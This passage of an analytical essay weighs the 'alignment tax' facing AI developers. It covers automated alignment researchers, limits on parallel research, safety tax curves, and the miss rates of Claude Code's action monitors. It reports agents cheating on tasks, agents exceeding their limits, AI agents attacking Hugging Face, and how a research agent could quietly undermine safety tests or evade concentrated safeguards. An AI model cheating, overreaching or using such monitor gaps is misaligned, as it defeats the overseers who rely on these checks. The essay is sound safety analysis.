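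In a later experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid about $4 an hour for each AI researcher and $150 an hour for human ones. At Leike's 1,000 per cent tax, the AI researcher would cost $44 an hour, still less than a third of the human rate. (The $4 leaves out the chips for training models, but human researchers need those too.)

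In the same project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Sonnet 5's best method closed 65 per cent of the gap within 60 hours, whereas Leike's pipeline took three months. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent.

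These results are for problems that a benchmark can score, and even for those problems they don't always carry over to other settings. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures they had chosen, and didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. A developer can evidently get a lot of alignment work done quickly and cheaply when a benchmark can score it, but it's still an open question whether the same is true of work that nobody knows how to score.

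### Work that more researchers can't speed up

If AI systems could do research for a few dollars an hour, a developer with a short lead could run thousands of them at once. Wen and colleagues suggest that this could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Nate Soares argues that some of the most important research can't go faster this way, because each step depends on the one before.

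He illustrates this with an invented project that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, none of which can be finished faster. Ten researchers would need 100 years to finish the project, 40 would need 25, and 4,000 would still need 25. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would make the project fail, even if the other 900 person-years of work were already done.

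Soares thinks that many people could study an AI's behaviour and inner workings in parallel, but that finding the right concepts is sequential work. He compares it to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without spending years rebuilding the underlying ideas. He also thinks some fields have to wait for a new generation of researchers who know the old framework well enough to see what is wrong with it.

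The argument predates the current race. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, suggested that faster growth could be bad for "friendly" AI, because friendly AI seemed to need a longer chain of sequential research than unfriendly AI. Christiano replied that this relied on many claims that were unlikely to all be true. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that time could matter even if none of the work was sequential. Suppose unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year. That leaves 100 years in which something might change the outcome. If the amount of work done each year grows by 5 per cent annually, that leaves only about 35 years.

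Recent work on the economics of takeoff also considers limits on parallel work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers, which he finds implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments have the same problem, since parts of a training run must wait for the results of earlier parts.

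Large teams also have to avoid doing the same work twice. Trammell suggests that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. They did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, so this problem may be easy to fix.

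But Trammell was writing mainly about research into AI capabilities, which weakens Soares's argument. If sequential steps slow capability research too, they don't by themselves put safety at a disadvantage. Soares's argument requires alignment research to be more sequential than capability research. He may be right, since developers have made their systems more capable largely by scaling up and running many experiments. But nobody can be sure without knowing what kind of work will solve alignment.

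The other reply to Soares is that AI researchers may think faster as well as being more numerous. Thinking faster shortens work that has to be done in sequence, which adding researchers can't do. Suppose a safety problem needs 24 months of human thought in sequence, followed by three months of observing a model. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes about two weeks, but the observation still takes three months, so a three-month lead is about two weeks too short.

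Sequential work can begin before the lead does. If a problem needs 25 years of such work and researchers began 24 years ago, the lead has to cover only the last year. A developer that has done nothing in advance needs a far longer lead for the same problem, and it can't shorten the work by hiring more people.

### A tax that rises and falls

People sometimes talk about solving alignment, after which the spending could stop, and sometimes about paying a tax, as if it would take a steady share of spending for ever. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, reconciles these by letting the tax change as a technology becomes more capable. If C is the total spent on capability so far, and S(C) is the total spending on safety that a technology at that level needs, then

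tax = S(C)/C.

Some problems need solving only once, after which S stops rising. If S stops at 50, the tax is 50 per cent when C is 100, 5 per cent at 1,000 and 0.5 per cent at 10,000. Fire-resistant materials are an example, because builders could keep using them in much larger buildings than anyone had first planned. In computer security, by contrast, each advance opens new ways to attack, so S keeps rising along with C, and the tax might stay at 20 per cent indefinitely. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every message slightly longer.

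Cotton-Barratt expects that the tax on a dangerous technology will typically rise to a peak and then fall. While the technology is weak, it needs little protection. Once it is mature, people have finished the research and need only routine safeguards. In between, they need both the research and the safeguards.

Cotton-Barratt considers the height of the tax's peak the most important thing to know. Developers could probably manage a tax that never went above 0.1 per cent, but if safety ever needed 1,000 times as much investment as capability, they would need very serious coordination. An average can hide a high peak. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on capability at each of four stages, and can afford to spend up to 20 per cent as much on safety. If every stage needs 10 per cent, it can always pay. If three stages need 1 per cent and one needs 37, the average is still 10 per cent,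 but the developer can't pay for the stage that needs 37. It could do some of the work early, though he notes that some kinds of safety work may be impossible to start before the technology reaches a certain level.

A sudden peak in the tax is harder to deal with than a gradual one. Suppose developers have spent 100 on capability and 10 on safety, and that this was enough. They spend another 20 on capability, and the required tax jumps to 50 per cent of capability spending. Their total safety spending must now reach 60, so 50 of the 70 they spend at this stage has to go on safety. If the advance had come from a lucky discovery that cost almost nothing, nearly all of their new spending would have to go on safety for a while.

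The length of the peak matters because people may accept a high tax more readily if it is almost a one-off. The level at which the tax finally settles comes last in Cotton-Barratt's ranking. Careful developers have plenty of time to lose ground to competitors at that stage, but the tax may be low.

A companion essay, *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024), places the peak for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt thinks that systems only about as able as people would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe. They would find it hard to build an independent power base or assemble a world-leading laboratory in secret, and a company watching for signs of a system quietly steering its work would have a good chance of stopping it. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of aligning it.

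The middle period is also when capability research is most likely to outpace safety research. AI may become superhuman in some fields while it is still poor at others. Capability research is easier to automate early because its results are easier to measure. Safety research may also need philosophical judgement, which Cotton-Barratt expects AI to acquire later. One commenter put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at only 30 or 40 per cent. Cotton-Barratt replied that aligning the next system requires a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions that cannot be tested directly.

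Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident about any of this, and recent events suggest the tax could rise sooner. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within a year. If Amodei is right, AI could do enormous damage before it reaches the level where Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax peaks.

If there is a peak, a developer should save most of its lead for it, much as Greenblatt's Plan C recommends. An earlier pause, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, helps with the peak only if the work done during the pause is still useful then. A developer could also misjudge the timing and still be saving its lead when the danger arrives.

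### Expensive safeguards for a few actions

The alignment tax may also vary from one task to the next. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that developers might get most of the available safety by keeping expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of an action by m, and developers use it on a fraction f of actions, it adds

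f × (m − 1)

to the total. A tenfold cost on 1 per cent of actions therefore adds 0.01 × 9, or 9 per cent. A hundredfold cost on 0.1 per cent of actions adds 9.9 per cent. Gooen concludes that researchers shouldn't dismiss a safety method just because it makes an AI 10 or 100 times as expensive to run.

This assumes that every action takes the same amount of computing. If the dangerous 1 per cent each took ten times as much as the others, they would account for about 9 per cent of the computing, and the tenfold safeguard would add about 83 per cent to the total.

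The harder problem is picking out the dangerous actions in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who have to approve every command eventually stop paying attention to what they approve, so the company built an automatic check. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a quick filter screens every action and errs on the side of blocking. A slower check then reasons about only the actions the filter flagged.

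gu-log (2026) lists Anthropic's results. In 10,000 real actions, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, and the two checks together wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent. But the slower check also cleared some actions that the filter had been right to flag. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than it should, the filter alone missed 6.6 per cent and the two checks together missed 17 per cent.

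Suppose that 1 per cent of actions are dangerous, that these error rates apply to them, and that each flagged action then goes to an agent costing ten times as much:

| Actions that get the expensive agent | Share of all actions | Added cost | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dangerous ones, picked out perfectly | 1% | 9% | None |
| Everything the quick filter flags | 9.3% | 84% | 6.6% |
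| Only what the slower check also flags | 1.2% | 11% | 17% |

The added cost can stay close to Gooen's estimate, but then about one dangerous action in six is missed. To catch more of them, the developer has to accept many false alarms. The automatic check may still be better than human review, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it caught more dangerous commands in testing than people did.

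Gooen's second suggestion avoids some of the detection problem. Companies give a few trusted people access to the bank account and make everyone else send them requests, so they don't have to guess which employee will misuse it. A developer could similarly allow only a small, closely watched set of agents to change a model's training or copy its weights. A commenter under *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* observed that AI companies already apply heavier safeguards to their more capable models, so part of this is existing practice.

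Concentrating safeguards on the most critical tasks fails if the danger is spread over many actions, as Gooen acknowledges. A research agent could undermine a safety test through a long series of small choices about what to look for and how to describe the results, none of which would look alarming alone. Gooen also counts frontier model development among the most critical tasks, so the expensive safeguards would fall on a leading developer's own research, where delays shorten its lead. An average of 9 per cent over all its customers would therefore understate what the developer was giving up.

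### When there is no method to price

All these calculations assume that a safe method exists and that someone could work out how large its tax is. At the maximum tax in LessWrong's entry, alignment is "functionally impossible". A developer without a method can't tell whether it faces that maximum or is close to finding a method with a manageable tax. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) sets out a scale for this uncertainty, building on a spectrum by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from very easy to impossible.

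The best answer to this objection is to estimate how likely a lead is to be long enough, rather than the average tax. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment takes two extra months, a 30 per cent chance that it takes a year, a 20 per cent chance that it takes ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody can do it. The average delay is meaningless here, because in one case alignment is never achieved. But a three-month lead would be enough with 30 per cent probability, an 18-month lead with 60 per cent, and a 50-year lead with 80 per cent. Lengthening the lead from three months to nine would not improve the chance of success, while lengthening it from nine to 13 would double it. These probabilities are guesses, but a developer that uses its lead for alignment work is making such a guess anyway.

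A developer might also be unable to tell whether it had done enough alignment work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research to align the next. They worry that even honest research could produce a convincing assessment that the next system is safe when it isn't. They set aside the cases where the AI sabotages the research or is known to have found no solution.

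Part of the reason is that people are poor judges of some of the work, such as deciding how much a test on a weak model reveals about a strong one. If developers train an AI on human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Its results may also share flaws. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 times if they fail independently, but one time in five if they share a single blind spot, even though passing all five looks reassuring.

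Human scientists have made such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without causing a catastrophe. But the decisive test of an alignment method may be to release the system, and a mistake could then cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

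This limits what Anthropic's cheap AI researchers can show. Chen and colleagues cite the same argument, and chose problems with clear benchmarks partly because of it. Even so, they caught agents trying to cheat in 2.4 per cent of runs. For harder problems, Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though they think neither is ready. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into easier ones. Until one of these methods is ready, a developer could use its whole lead for alignment work and still not know how much that work had achieved.

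### What a rough figure can rule out

Despite these objections, a single rough figure for the alignment tax is useful for rejecting plans. One unavoidable delay longer than the lead is enough to show that the lead is too short. If some essential research takes two years of sequential work, a three-month lead won't cover it, whatever filters and AI labour cost. Approving a plan is much harder, because the developer has to show that it can meet every kind of demand the plan makes, including when those demands peak.

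A rough estimate of the slowdown needed is good enough if it is much longer than the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he means six years and that is three times too high, the work would still take two years, at least twice the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American companies lead China. The American lead alone would still be too short to reach that level of safety.

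A rough figure is much less useful for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead could perhaps cover the work if it took half that time (6 to 12 months), but clearly not if it took twice as long (two to four years). To choose between those cases, we would need to know how much of the work is sequential and how much of it AI can speed up.
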